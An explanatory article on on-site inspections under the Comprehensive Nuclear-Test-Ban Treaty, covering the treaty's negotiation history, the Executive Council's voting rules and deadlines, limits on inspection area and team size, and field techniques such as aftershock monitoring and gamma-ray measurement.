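# On-site inspection under the nuclear test ban treaty: its procedures and its full-scale field exercises

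## What an on-site inspection is and why none has taken place

An on-site inspection is a search, on the ground and from the air, to establish whether a nuclear explosion took place. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gives each member the right to request one on the territory of any other member, and up to 40 inspectors would then search as much as 1,000 square kilometres. No inspection has taken place, because the treaty, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in September 1996, is still not in force thirty years later. The evidence on whether an inspection would work therefore comes from rehearsals, mainly three large ones in Kazakhstan (2008), Jordan (2014) and Namibia (2026).

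### The ban and the means of checking it

More than 2,000 nuclear explosions took place before the treaty, over half of them American, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026) by Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group. Each member of the treaty undertakes not to carry out any nuclear explosion, whether to test a weapon or for some other purpose, and to prevent any such explosion in places under its jurisdiction or control. The official text, published by the test ban organization in Vienna (CTBTO) as *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), sets no threshold below which an explosion would be lawful and does not define a nuclear explosion. According to Kimball, the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty all take the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. On that reading, a state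 may still carry out "subcritical" experiments, in which chemical explosives compress nuclear material without starting such a reaction.

Article IV of the treaty provides four means of checking compliance. The largest is the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network that will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when complete. Its 170 seismic stations record waves in the ground, 11 hydroacoustic stations listen for sound in the oceans, and 60 infrasound stations pick up very low-frequency sound in the air. Another 80 stations collect radioactive particles, and half of them will also collect radioactive noble gases. Most of the network already runs provisionally, and 293 stations had passed certification by the end of 2025, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A data centre in Vienna processes the recordings and sends the raw data and its analyses to the states that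 have signed the treaty.

Under consultation and clarification, a state with a suspicion should, whenever possible, first try to clear it up with the other state, either directly or through the organization. The state that receives such a request must answer within 48 hours. A member may still request an inspection without first asking for an explanation. Confidence-building measures address large chemical explosions, such as mining blasts, which can produce signals that analysts might misread. Members cooperate to explain these signals and to calibrate the monitoring stations. The remaining means, on-site inspection, is the only one that sends investigators to the place where the suspicious event happened.

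### Why a seismic signal may not settle the matter

Analysts locate an underground event by comparing the times at which its waves reach different stations. They can often tell something about its cause from the kinds of waves it produces. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and sends out strong compressional waves, whereas an earthquake, in which blocks of rock slip past each other, usually produces more shear waves. Comparing the two kinds of waves works well for a large event recorded at many stations, but it may not work for a small one that only one or two stations pick up. Even a clear result only separates explosions from earthquakes, because a chemical explosion and a nuclear one of the same size can look much alike on a seismogram.

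Radioactive traces could show that an underground explosion was nuclear, but only if they leak out and reach a radionuclide station. When a station detects radioactive xenon, the noble gas of most interest, analysts still have to distinguish it from the variable background that is always present in the atmosphere.

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of having conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The same day Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, said that the monitoring system can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb, and that it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test (CTBTO, 2026). Li Song, China's ambassador to the international organizations in Vienna, cited Floyd's words when he rejected the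 accusation in an interview published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

Eleven days later, CTBTO (2026) published a fuller account. The stations had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart and both far below the 500-tonne level. Floyd said that nobody could confidently assess their cause from those data alone. This second statement did not support the United States, but it showed that the first had not cleared China. The published coordinates are nearly 60 kilometres apart, too far for both to fit in a square of 1,000 square kilometres.

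Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that the Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR could also neither confirm nor refute the allegation. NORSAR found a small signal from the region of Lop Nur, China's former test site. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion, but NORSAR warned that natural earthquakes can show the same pattern when the evidence comes mainly from a single good station.

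DiNanno had also alleged that China hid its tests by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy passes into the rock. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which said that decoupling reduces apparent yield by a factor of 70 in the best case on record, in salt, and by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock of the kind found at Lop Nur. A 500-tonne explosion in such rock would then look like one of 12 to 25 tonnes. Two experts at a US weapons laboratory think that the network may detect even a blast of a few tonnes at known test sites, where analysts have recordings of past explosions for comparison. But detection alone does not show what an event was, and explosions under 100 tonnes can still be useful to weapon designers.

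States are trying to narrow the gap through research. The United States set off an underground chemical explosion on 30 September 2026 to get better at detecting small nuclear ones, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The more direct remedy is to send people to look for signs that distant instruments cannot detect, such as disturbed ground, small aftershocks or radioactive gas in the soil. Kimball argues that disputes like the one over Lop Nur stay open because nobody can request an inspection. This seems right in general, but an inspection would have helped little in that case. Inspections work best soon after an event, because most aftershocks and short-lived gases fade within weeks or months, and the accusation came more than five years later.

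### What an inspection is for and who judges the result

Under the treaty, the "sole purpose" of an on-site inspection is to clarify whether a nuclear explosion has been carried out in violation of the ban and, "to the extent possible", to gather any facts that might help to identify a possible violator. The violator may seem obvious if the explosion took place on a state's own territory, but much less so if it took place on the high seas, where members may also request an inspection. Because the purpose is limited to these matters, a team that came across an unrelated military secret would have no mandate to record it.

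An on-site inspection is a challenge inspection, meaning one that a state demands of another on suspicion. The team would start with an area in which a nuclear explosion may have happened. The better-known inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, know in advance what a site is and what it should contain, because they regularly visit nuclear plants that a state has declared and compare the operator's records with the material they find there. The test ban treaty has no routine visits or list of declared sites. The requesting state must base its demand on data from the monitoring system, on technical information it has gathered itself, for example by satellite, or on both. A 51-member Executive Council would then vote on whether to approve the inspection.

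The inspectors' report would contain factual findings, a description of what they did, and an account of how far the inspected state cooperated and gave access. It would not judge whether the state had violated the treaty. Inspectors who disagree may attach their differing observations. The inspected state has 48 hours to comment on the draft, and its comments go into the annex. The Executive Council then reviews the report and considers whether a violation occurred and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If the council thinks further action is necessary, member states can suspend a state's rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures or take the case to the United Nations.

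The data centre works under the same restriction. Its analysts may screen out events that look natural or non-nuclear, but the member states make the final judgement on the nature of any event. A technically good inspection could therefore still leave the council divided, though the members would have much better facts to discuss than they had in February 2026.

### Why no state can request one

The obstacle is Article XIV, under which the treaty enters into force 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. All 44 took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, and had nuclear power or research reactors according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The rule ensures that the countries most able to build a bomb would be bound by the treaty from its first day, but it also allows any one of the 44 to block its entry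 into force.

By October 2026 the treaty had 188 signatures. Tonga had become the 179th state to ratify on 7 July, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). Tonga is not one of the 44, however, so its ratification brought entry into force no closer. Nine of the 44 are still missing:

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Signed, no ratification in effect | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia, United States |
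| Not signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, which it presented as putting itself on the same footing as the United States. It remains a signatory and has continued to take part in the technical work. In 2025 the CTBTO held a training programme in Dubna for the operators of Russian monitoring stations, and Russian experts joined the Namibia exercise.

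Political support for the test ban has weakened. President Donald Trump said on 30 October 2025 that the United States, which last tested in 1992, would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. The United States later accused China of testing, which China called a pretext for resuming US tests. The United States has also accused Russia of very small tests, and Kimball notes that nobody has independently confirmed either charge. In the September version of the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Kimball said that the Trump administration had taken no active steps in 2026 to resume explosive testing, but he believed that the White House was still exploring its options. Floyd expressed his own worry in an interview published during the Namibia exercise, Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), whose title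 translates roughly as "It troubles me when states allow for a return to nuclear testing".

Members cannot shorten the list of 44 by amending the treaty, because they can amend it only after it enters into force. States that have ratified may hold conferences to find ways of speeding up the remaining ratifications, and the fourteenth met in New York in 2025. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports a further appeal for ratification in August 2026, when the organization was also short of money.

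Until the nine states ratify, no one can act on a request for an inspection. The Executive Council that would vote on it does not exist, and no state is yet bound to admit inspectors. Some have proposed voluntary substitutes. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China observe one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. Such visits might build trust at known test sites, but they would not replace the right to search a place that a state has not offered to show.

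### Preparing for an inspection before the treaty is in force

The treaty requires its verification regime to be operational on the day the treaty enters into force, so the regime has to be built beforehand. In November 1996 the signatory states set up a Preparatory Commission, to which they all belong, and its provisional secretariat started work in Vienna in March 1997. People usually mean this commission when they say CTBTO, although the permanent organization will exist only once the treaty enters into force. At the end of 2025 the secretariat had 325 staff on fixed-term appointments, 33 of them in the on-site inspection division.

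Those 33 are experts nominated by signatory states, not a standing force of inspectors. The secretariat trains such experts as surrogate inspectors, who play the part of inspectors in exercises because real ones can't be appointed until the treaty enters into force. In 2025 the roster had 140 members from earlier training cycles, and another 96 people were in training. Together they came from 74 states.

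At first the secretariat rehearsed parts of an inspection separately. For example, a 2004 exercise in Slovakia covered aftershock monitoring, and a 2006 exercise in Croatia covered logistics and running a camp. An integrated field exercise rehearses nearly all phases of an inspection at full scale, with the techniques, logistics and negotiations going on together. The Kazakhstan exercise, the first of these, ran from the launch procedures in Vienna through the fieldwork to the submission of reports, according to CTBTO's 2009 brochure *On-site inspections*. The secretariat now also holds smaller build-up exercises, which rehearse one or more phases in preparation for the integrated exercise.

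Experts write a scenario for an integrated field exercise because there is no real explosion to find. In Namibia, they also placed physical evidence in the landscape for the inspection team to discover, without using any nuclear material. One group of participants acts as the inspection team. Another plays the inspected state and negotiates with the team over what the inspectors may see, and others represent the states that asked for the inspection.

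## Limits on time, area and team size

Section D of the treaty's Article IV covers requests for an inspection and votes on them, and Part II of its Protocol contains the detailed procedures. Many of these rules are compromises. During the negotiations of 1994 to 1996, the United States and most Western delegations wanted inspectors to arrive quickly, before the evidence faded or someone destroyed it. China, India, Pakistan, Russia, Israel and a number of non-aligned countries worried more that other governments would use inspections to harass them or spy on their military sites, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a history of the talks.

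### Asking for an explanation

Clarification is optional, but a state that skips it must explain why in its request for an inspection. The simplest route is to ask the other state directly, which then has 48 hours to reply. A state can also ask through the Executive Council, which may take four days: up to 24 hours for the Council to pass on the question, 48 hours for the reply, and 24 hours for the Council to forward it. If the reply seems inadequate, the state can ask for more and then call for a Council meeting. It keeps its right to request an inspection throughout. The treaty sets no deadline for a request, so a cautious government could spend a week or more on questions while the evidence fades.

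In September 1995 the negotiators still disagreed widely on this point. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1995) includes a draft from that month with the disputed wording in square brackets. One version would have made clarification compulsory before any request. Under another proposal, the secretariat would have evaluated each request together with experts from the accused state. The secretariat would have had up to ten days to write a report, and the Council would have based its decision on that report.

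The final treaty contains neither of these rules. Instead, a second round of clarification runs alongside the Council's deliberations. As soon as a request arrives, the Director-General, who would head the permanent organization's secretariat, must ask the accused state for an explanation. That state has 72 hours to give one, but the Council does not have to wait for it. According to a US government analysis of the treaty, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, a compulsory wait could have prevented inspectors from detecting the shorter-lived effects of an explosion, and a state that answers late may find that the Council has already approved the inspection.

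### What a request must contain

Only a member state can request an inspection. The 1995 draft included an option for the secretariat to do so as well, but this did not survive. According to the treaty text published by CTBTO, the request must give:

- the estimated location and depth of the event, with the possible error;
- its estimated time, again with the possible error;
- its probable environment, for example underground or under water;
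- the proposed boundaries of the inspection area, drawn on a map;
- the state or states to inspect, or a note that the area belongs to no state;
- all the data on which the request rests;
- the result of any clarification, or the reason why there was none;
- the details of an observer, if the requesting state wants to send one.

A state can fill in this list only for an event that has already happened. Another option in the 1995 draft would have allowed inspections when an explosion seemed imminent. Under the final text, a government that sees another state preparing a test shaft can ask about the shaft but cannot send inspectors.

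The negotiators argued for a long time about which data could support a request for an inspection. The United States insisted on admitting data from "national technical means", a state's own satellites and other sensors, and called the matter a "treaty breaker". The Acronym Institute reports that if they could not use such data, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were expected to tell the Senate that the treaty was unverifiable. China and Pakistan objected that only a few states had these means and could use them selectively. Iran proposed that requests should rest on data from the International Monitoring System alone, and France proposed giving the two kinds of data different weight. The final text admits both kinds, provided that a state has collected its own data in line with international law. Russia understood this condition to exclude espionage.

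The requesting state sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General must acknowledge it within two hours, pass it to the accused state within six, and send it to all members within 24. If something is missing, the Director-General helps the requesting state complete it. The secretariat may start preparing only when the request is complete, but according to the Federation of American Scientists text, the Council's time runs from when it receives the original version. An incomplete request therefore leaves the inspectors less time to prepare.

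### The vote to begin

The Council has 96 hours to decide, and an inspection needs at least 30 votes from its 51 members. Abstentions and absences have the same effect as votes against, so 22 members can block an inspection by not supporting it. The requesting state and the accused state may join the debate without voting. The US analysis discusses this rule only for states that do not sit on the Council, so it is unclear whether a Council member would lose its vote in a dispute to which it is a party.

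The distribution of seats makes the threshold harder to reach than it appears. Africa has ten seats; North America and Western Europe, ten; Latin America and the Caribbean, nine; South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East, eight; Eastern Europe, seven; and the Middle East and South Asia, seven. The three largest groups together have 29 votes, so even if all their members voted in favour, the requesting state would still need support from a fourth region.

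The last major dispute about inspections was over the Council's vote. The United States preferred what negotiators called a "red light" procedure, in which an inspection goes ahead unless the Council stops it. China and the other wary states wanted a "green light" procedure, in which an inspection goes ahead only if two-thirds or three-quarters of the Council approve. The Conference on Disarmament draft contains both procedures. One version gives the Council as little as 12 hours to stop an inspection, and another gives it seven days to decide whether to allow one.

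In 1996 Iran and Australia each proposed a complete model treaty that divided the inspection into two phases. Under Iran's proposal, the first phase would start unless three-quarters of the Council objected. Under Australia's, a request that used data from the monitoring system would start the first phase unless two-thirds objected, while a request based only on national data would need the approval of two-thirds. Both proposals required a two-thirds vote of the Council to begin the more intrusive second phase.

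Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the talks, instead proposed in his draft of 28 May 1996 that an inspection should need approval by a simple majority of the Council, or 26 votes. The United States thought this too strict but could accept it. China did not accept it, and its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that launching an inspection was a matter of substance, which the Council otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority. Britain, France, Russia and China were willing to accept three-fifths. In talks with the United States in August, Sha said that China could not sign without a higher threshold, and the two sides settled on 30 votes, one fewer than three-fifths of the 51-member Council would have required. According to the Acronym Institute, this was the only substantive change to the text that Ramaker had declared final on 28 June.

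The result reverses the order that Iran and Australia had proposed. The vote that is harder to win now comes at the start, when delay damages the evidence most, and the second stage goes ahead by default. This gives a state protection against an inspection starting, but little against a longer one once it has lost the first vote.

### Penalties for abusive requests

A state is not penalized just because its request falls short of 30 votes. But if the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it must consider whether to act against the requesting state. It can make that state pay for the secretariat's preparations. It can also suspend the state's right to request inspections or to serve on the Council, for as long as the Council chooses.

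Some negotiators wanted stronger penalties for abusive requests. The 1995 draft included options to exclude a state that made one from decision-making for up to five or ten years, and to let the inspected state claim damages. The final treaty does not set a separate voting threshold for penalties, so the general rule for matters of substance would presumably apply. The Council would then need 34 votes to punish an abusive request, more than it needs to approve an inspection.

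### From approval to the first day of fieldwork

The inspection team must arrive at the point of entry within six days of the Council's receipt of the request. If the Council takes all of its 96 hours to decide, only two days remain between approval and arrival. The secretariat can start preparing before the vote, but whether it could meet this deadline in practice is uncertain. The Director-General must give the inspected state at least 24 hours' notice of the team's arrival.

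Several rules make it harder for a state to delay the team. Each member must designate its points of entry in advance, and the team must be able to reach any possible inspection area from at least one of them within 24 hours. A state must issue visas within 48 hours of an application or immediately on arrival. It may refuse individual inspectors when their names first go on the general list or object to them later, but once it has been notified of an inspection, it cannot reject anyone named for it. The US government's analysis of the Protocol says this last rule is meant to stop a state from using objections to delay or prevent an inspection.

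At the point of entry, the team leader presents the inspection mandate and an initial plan. The state briefs the team on terrain, safety, confidentiality and logistics, and may check that the equipment is on the approved list. The state must do everything in its power to get the team and its equipment to the inspection area within 36 hours of arrival, unless the two sides agree on another time. Fieldwork must in any case begin within 72 hours of arrival.

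### Later votes and the end of the inspection

The team must send the Council a progress report within 25 days of the approval. This report ends the initial period, in which the team may use only the less intrusive techniques. The continuation period follows unless the Council stops it. The inspection may last for 60 days from the approval, and the Council can extend it by up to 70 days if the team says it needs the time to fulfil its mandate. The team may also propose drilling for radioactive samples, but drilling always needs a separate vote.

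| Question before the Council | Time to decide | Votes needed | If the votes are not there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the inspection | 96 hours | 30 in favour | No inspection |
| Continue after the progress report | 72 hours | 26 to stop it | The inspection continues |
| Allow drilling | 72 hours | 26 in favour | No drilling |
| Extend beyond 60 days | 72 hours | 26 in favour | The inspection ends on time |
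| End early, on the team's recommendation | 72 hours | 34 to keep it going | The inspection ends |

The team can recommend ending the inspection early only after the continuation period has begun. The Council would then need the votes of two-thirds of all its members to make the team stay.

A calendar shows how the deadlines fit together. Suppose that a request reaches the Council at noon on 1 March and that everyone uses all the time allowed:

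| Day | Date | Latest time for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | Receipt of the request |
| 4 | 5 March | The Council's decision |
| 6 | 7 March | Arrival at the point of entry |
| 9 | 10 March | Start of fieldwork |
| 29 | 30 March | Progress report |
| 32 | 2 April | A decision by the Council to stop |
| 64 | 4 May | End of an inspection without an extension |
| 134 | 13 July | End of an inspection with the full extension |

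On this calendar, the team has 20 days in the field before its progress report is due and 55 days in all without an extension. Each period is five days shorter than the limits of 25 and 60 days because those count from the approval, when the team may not yet have left for the inspected state.

A faster vote by the Council gives the team more time only if the team also travels sooner. If the Council approved the request on day 1, the progress report would be due on day 26 and the inspection would end on day 61, but the deadline for arrival would still be day 6 and fieldwork could begin as late as day 9. A start on day 9 would leave only 17 days of fieldwork in the initial period.

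The Protocol allows the first group of techniques for up to 25 days after the inspection is approved, and the fuller set once the continuation is approved. On a strict reading, a team that reports on the last day might have to stop work around day 29 for up to three days while the Council considers its report. The team could avoid this by reporting early, which the rules permit.

The calendar also leaves out the time before the request. If the suspicious event was on 22 February, and the requesting state spent several days on analysis and then asked for an explanation, fieldwork could start 16 days after the event even if everyone met their deadlines.

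### The inspection area

The inspection area must be continuous and no larger than 1,000 square kilometres, and no straight line across it may be longer than 50 kilometres. The 50-kilometre limit rules out long, thin areas. The US analysis of the Protocol gives the example of a strip one kilometre wide and 1,000 kilometres long, which would meet the size limit but let inspectors cross a whole country.

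The limits on area and distance both matter in practice. A circle of 1,000 square kilometres, about 36 kilometres across, would be lawful, as would a square of the same area, with sides of just under 32 kilometres and a diagonal of 45. A rectangle of that area can be at most about 45 kilometres long and 22 wide, because its diagonal then reaches the 50-kilometre limit. A circle 50 kilometres across would exceed the area limit, at nearly 2,000 square kilometres.

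The 1995 draft offered a choice between 1,000 and 100 square kilometres, and between 50 and 5 kilometres. It does not name the supporters of each figure, though the smaller ones would clearly have suited states that worried about spying. A circle of 100 square kilometres has a radius of less than six kilometres, so it would miss the explosion site if the estimated location were wrong by more than that. Other proposals in the draft required the area to be as small as the monitoring stations' precision allowed. The final rules on the area contain no such requirement, only the fixed maximum.

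The right size for the inspection area depends on how well analysts can locate the event. They usually give the most likely point and an ellipse that has a stated chance, often 90 percent, of containing the true location. The ellipse tends to be small and nearly round when many stations surround the event. It grows when only a few stations record the event, and it stretches out when the stations all lie in similar directions from it. An ellipse 50 kilometres long and 25 wide would just fit within the limits on both area and length.

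A weak event might have a 90 percent ellipse 80 kilometres long and 30 wide, covering about 1,900 square kilometres, nearly twice what the team may search. The requesting state would have to choose part of it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, even the best permitted area, centred on the most likely point, would have only about a 70 percent chance of containing the site. The inspectors could do everything right and still find nothing because the site was outside their search area. Other evidence, such as satellite images of a tunnel entrance or recordings from nearby national stations, might allow a better choice.

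The requesting state proposes the boundaries of the inspection area, but the Director-General sets them in the inspection mandate, in consultation with that state and using all the technical information available. The boundaries seem hard to change once the mandate is issued. The Protocol allows the Director-General to update the planned activities, the names of the team and the equipment list after a later vote by the Council, but it does not mention updating the boundaries.

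If the first area was wrong, a state would therefore probably have to make a new request and win another 30 votes. It could not ask for two inspections at once from the start, because no state has to accept more than one at a time. In the example above, a second team might not begin work until May, when many of the aftershocks and short-lived gases would have gone. The two small events near Lop Nur in 2020 would have posed this problem, because they were too far apart for one inspection area.

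If an ellipse crosses the border between two members of the treaty, one inspection area may extend into both countries, but its total size is still limited to 1,000 square kilometres. The rules apply to each country, so both would have the rights of an inspected state, and the team would have to deal with two governments on entry, access and equipment. No citizen of either country could serve on the team.

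If the neighbour is not a member, the team would have to stop at the border, even if half of the ellipse lay beyond it. A request can cover only places under the jurisdiction or control of a member, or places such as the high seas that belong to no state. Such cases would probably be rare, because the treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 named states have ratified it, though a member could later withdraw.

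The Protocol has special rules for places that one state controls on another's territory, such as foreign military bases. A member that controls a base in a non-member's territory must take all necessary measures to get the inspectors in and, if it fails, must show that it tried. A member with a non-member's base on its own territory has a similar duty, within the limits of international law.

### The team and its flights

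No more than 40 team members may be in the inspected state at any one time, except during drilling. The US analysis says only that drilling could require more people, and the Protocol sets no higher limit for it. The 40 include inspectors and inspection assistants, such as technicians, administrative staff, aircrew and interpreters, so each assistant leaves one fewer place for an inspector. The Director-General chooses the team from the approved list and must keep it to the minimum necessary. Citizens of the requesting state cannot be members, but that state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees. Several requesting states may together send up to three observers.

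The cap applies to the number of people present at once, so specialists could replace each other as the work changes. The Director-General may revise the names when a decision of the Council makes this necessary, for example when the inspection enters the continuation period. Even so, if all 40 people searched on foot, each would have to cover 25 square kilometres.

Flights over the area are therefore valuable, but the Protocol limits them. The team has a right to an initial overflight of up to 12 hours in total, which it should make as soon as practically possible. It must use a fairly slow aeroplane or helicopter, stay within the inspection area and fly no higher than 1,500 metres above the ground. Up to four team members and two representatives of the inspected state may be on board. The inspected state may insist on providing the aircraft and crew, and it may restrict flights over sensitive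 sites.

Twelve hours are enough for a first look at the whole area but not for a detailed survey. A helicopter flying at 100 kilometres an hour could cover 1,200 kilometres in that time. If it flew in parallel lines over the full 1,000 square kilometres, the lines would be more than 800 metres apart, even without counting the turns. On this first overflight, the team may use only binoculars, video and hand-held cameras, and passive devices for finding the aircraft's position. It may use infrared imaging, gamma-ray detectors and magnetic sensors only on additional flights, each of which needs the inspected state's agreement.

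## The search techniques and the order in which they are used

The traces that inspectors can find from the air or on foot depend on how the explosion affected the rock. Paragraph 69 of Part II of the Protocol lists the techniques inspectors may use, which detect different traces. Most of these traces can also have causes other than a nuclear explosion, so the team needs several kinds of evidence from the same place.

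### What an underground explosion leaves behind

A nuclear explosion deep underground vaporizes and melts the nearest rock and pushes the surrounding rock outward, leaving a roughly spherical cavity full of hot gas. The radius of the cavity grows with the cube root of the explosive power, so an explosion eight times as strong leaves a cavity only twice as wide. As the gas cools and its pressure drops, the roof often collapses. The rock above then falls in too, forming a column of rubble called a chimney that extends upward. If the chimney reaches the surface, the ground sinks and forms a crater.

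Two American tests in Nevada affected the surface very differently. The Diluted Waters test of 1965, which had a yield below 20 kilotons, left a crater 97 feet (30 metres) deep (Baciak, Milbrath and colleagues, 2012, *Investigation of CTBT OSI Radionuclide Techniques at the DILUTED WATERS Nuclear Test*). A 1989 test took place at a depth of 600 metres, and its chimney stopped 200 metres below the surface (Carrigan, Sun and colleagues, 2016, *Delayed signatures of underground nuclear explosions*). An inspector walking over that site might notice nothing unusual.

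The explosion also strains the surrounding rock, which then settles in a series of small aftershocks. Radioactive particles usually stay in the explosion chamber, according to CTBTO's *New noble gas system installed*, but noble gases hardly react with other substances and may escape through cracks. Preparations for the explosion also leave traces, such as access roads, heaps of excavated rock, steel pipe and cables.

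| Trace | Techniques that look for it | First allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Craters, cracks, roads, heaps of rock | Visual observation, photography, multispectral imaging | Initial period |
| Aftershocks | Passive seismic monitoring | Initial period |
| Radioactive particles on the ground | Gamma measurement, soil and water samples | Initial period |
| Radioactive noble gases | Samples of air and soil gas | Initial period |
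| Cavity and chimney | Resonance and active seismology, gravity mapping | Continuation period |
| Buried metal, cables and filled-in shafts | Magnetic mapping, ground-penetrating radar, electrical measurements | Continuation period |
| Radioactive debris at depth | Drilling | After a separate vote |

### Why the less intrusive techniques come first

The treaty requires the organization to verify compliance in the least intrusive manner that still allows timely and efficient work. An active seismic survey is intrusive because it disturbs the ground, which the crew has to shake with a heavy weight, a vibrating truck or a small explosive charge. Radar and electrical surveys can reveal too much, since they pick up buried pipes, cables and bunkers whether or not these have anything to do with a nuclear test.

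This order also mostly matches how long the evidence lasts. Aftershocks and short-lived gases fade within weeks, while a rubble chimney or a length of steel pipe will still be there in the second month. The later techniques also take a lot of time and cover very limited areas, according to CTBTO's 2009 brochure on inspections, so a team would gain little from them before it knew where to look.

Magnetic mapping from a helicopter is an exception, because it can cover large areas quickly and might detect an unnoticed steel-lined borehole. The Protocol lists it among the methods for additional flights, but the staging rule appears to postpone it to the continuation period. The inspectors would then have to choose their first search areas without it.

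The initial techniques remain available throughout the inspection. If the team asks for more than 60 days, it must tell the Executive Council which techniques it plans to use in the extra time.

### Finding positions and looking at the ground

Position finding comes first on the Protocol's list. The team uses satellite receivers to confirm that it is inside the inspection area and to record the coordinates of everything it finds, so that one group can return to a spot that another has marked. When Baciak and colleagues planned their 2012 survey of the Diluted Waters site, they took coordinates from Google Earth. Some were wrong by several tens of metres, so they needed extra approvals before they could work where they had intended. In an inspection, an error of that size could put a sample on the wrong side of a boundary or cause a later crew to miss a narrow shaft.

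Visual observation covers the largest area. From the air, inspectors can look for craters, fresh cracks, rockfalls, new tracks and levelled pads where a drilling rig might have stood. On foot and in tunnels, they can examine details such as cables leading into a sealed borehole. Multispectral imaging records several bands of light, including infrared, and may reveal recently turned soil or damaged plants that look normal to the eye.

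Many innocent activities can look much like a nuclear test. The CTBTO's *2009 Noble Gas Field Operations Test* points out that mining companies also set off underground explosions, which cause seismic activity too. A quarry, a sinkhole or a new well could attract the inspectors' attention, and rain or wind could erase the tracks around a real test site.

### Recording aftershocks

Passive seismic monitoring can narrow the search more than any other technique used in the initial period, if the ground is still moving. Inspectors place sensitive instruments across the area, often in small groups with the instruments a short distance apart. Differences in a tremor's arrival time within a group give its direction, and several groups together give its location. A cluster of shallow tremors may mark the damaged rock around a cavity.

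The instruments have to be close because the tremors are weak. Ford and Walter (2023), in *The observed inefficiency of explosions to produce large aftershocks*, found that an explosion's largest aftershock is on average 2.5 magnitude units smaller than the explosion, compared with 1.2 units for an earthquake. The largest aftershock of a magnitude 4 explosion would therefore typically be about magnitude 1.5, and usually between 0 and 3. They also examined 202 nuclear tests in Nevada between 1968 and 1992. A regional earthquake catalogue contained aftershocks for 134 of them. The other 68 may have had aftershocks too small for the regional network to detect.

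Aftershocks usually die away according to Omori's law, which gives their rate as

n(t) = K / t^p

where n is the number per day, t is the time since the explosion in days, K depends on how many aftershocks the explosion produces, and p sets the speed of the decline. Ford and Walter report that explosions and earthquakes have similar decay rates, but that explosions produce far fewer aftershocks. If p is 1, the daily number on day 9 is one-ninth of the number on day 1, and on day 29 it is one twenty-ninth. If p is 1.3, the figures fall to about 6 percent and 1 percent.

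Better instruments can make up for part of this decline. Aftershocks usually become about ten times as common with each one-unit decrease in magnitude. A network that can detect tremors 1.5 units smaller will therefore record about 30 times as many, enough to offset the fall from day 1 to day 29 if p is 1. But noise from wind, traffic and the team's own generators most easily hides the smallest tremors.

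A very small explosion may leave no aftershocks to record. *Analysis of Source Physics Experiment Explosion Triggered Aftershocks* (2020) describes four chemical explosions in a Nevada borehole in 2018 and 2019. The 50-ton explosion set off thousands of tiny aftershocks and the 10-ton one hundreds, but the researchers observed none after the two 1-ton explosions. At North Korea's test site, by contrast, tremors have continued for more than seven years since the sixth announced test in 2017. *Aftershock emission at the DPRK Punggye-ri test site is continuing* reports that they have become more frequent since the second half of 2023, contrary to Omori's law. Such a long sequence might help a late inspection, but the inspectors could not count on one.

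Natural earthquakes are the main source of false leads. Ford and Walter estimate that the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 3 or more within 10 kilometres of a point at the Nevada site is around 0.5 percent in a month. If the tenfold rule holds for smaller events, the same circle would have about five natural tremors of magnitude 0 or more a month, and a full inspection area would have about 16. A few scattered tremors would therefore be weak evidence of a nuclear explosion.

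Even a tight cluster of aftershocks would not show that an explosion was nuclear. Ford and Walter reviewed the evidence and found no report that chemical and nuclear explosions of similar size and setting produce different aftershocks. A collapsing cavity can cause an unusually large tremor, but old mines also collapse.

### Measuring gamma rays and sampling the soil

Many radioactive substances give off gamma rays with characteristic energies, so a suitable detector can identify the substance and measure how much there is. The team can carry detectors in an aircraft, drive them across the ground or set them on tripods. *In Situ High-resolution Gamma Spectroscopy* (Wimer and Kreek, 2014), a draft procedure for inspections, describes a detector standing one metre above the ground. The intensity of gamma rays drops to about 37 percent after they travel through 43 metres of air for americium-241,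 104 metres for caesium-137 and 160 metres for lanthanum-140. One reading therefore covers a much larger area of ground than a soil sample.

Covering the whole area from a vehicle would still take too long. In one survey at Diluted Waters, Baciak and colleagues drove in lines 50 metres apart. At that spacing, covering 1,000 square kilometres would require 20,000 kilometres of driving, even if the whole area were accessible. A helicopter could search much faster from higher up, but if the inspected state refused such flights, the team would depend on other clues to decide where to drive.

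In the field, uneven ground shields part of the radiation. Wimer and Kreek note that readings in the desert are often about half what perfectly flat ground would give. Rain washes caesium and iodine several centimetres into the soil within weeks or months, which weakens the signal further. Ratios between substances with similar gamma energies are more reliable than absolute amounts.

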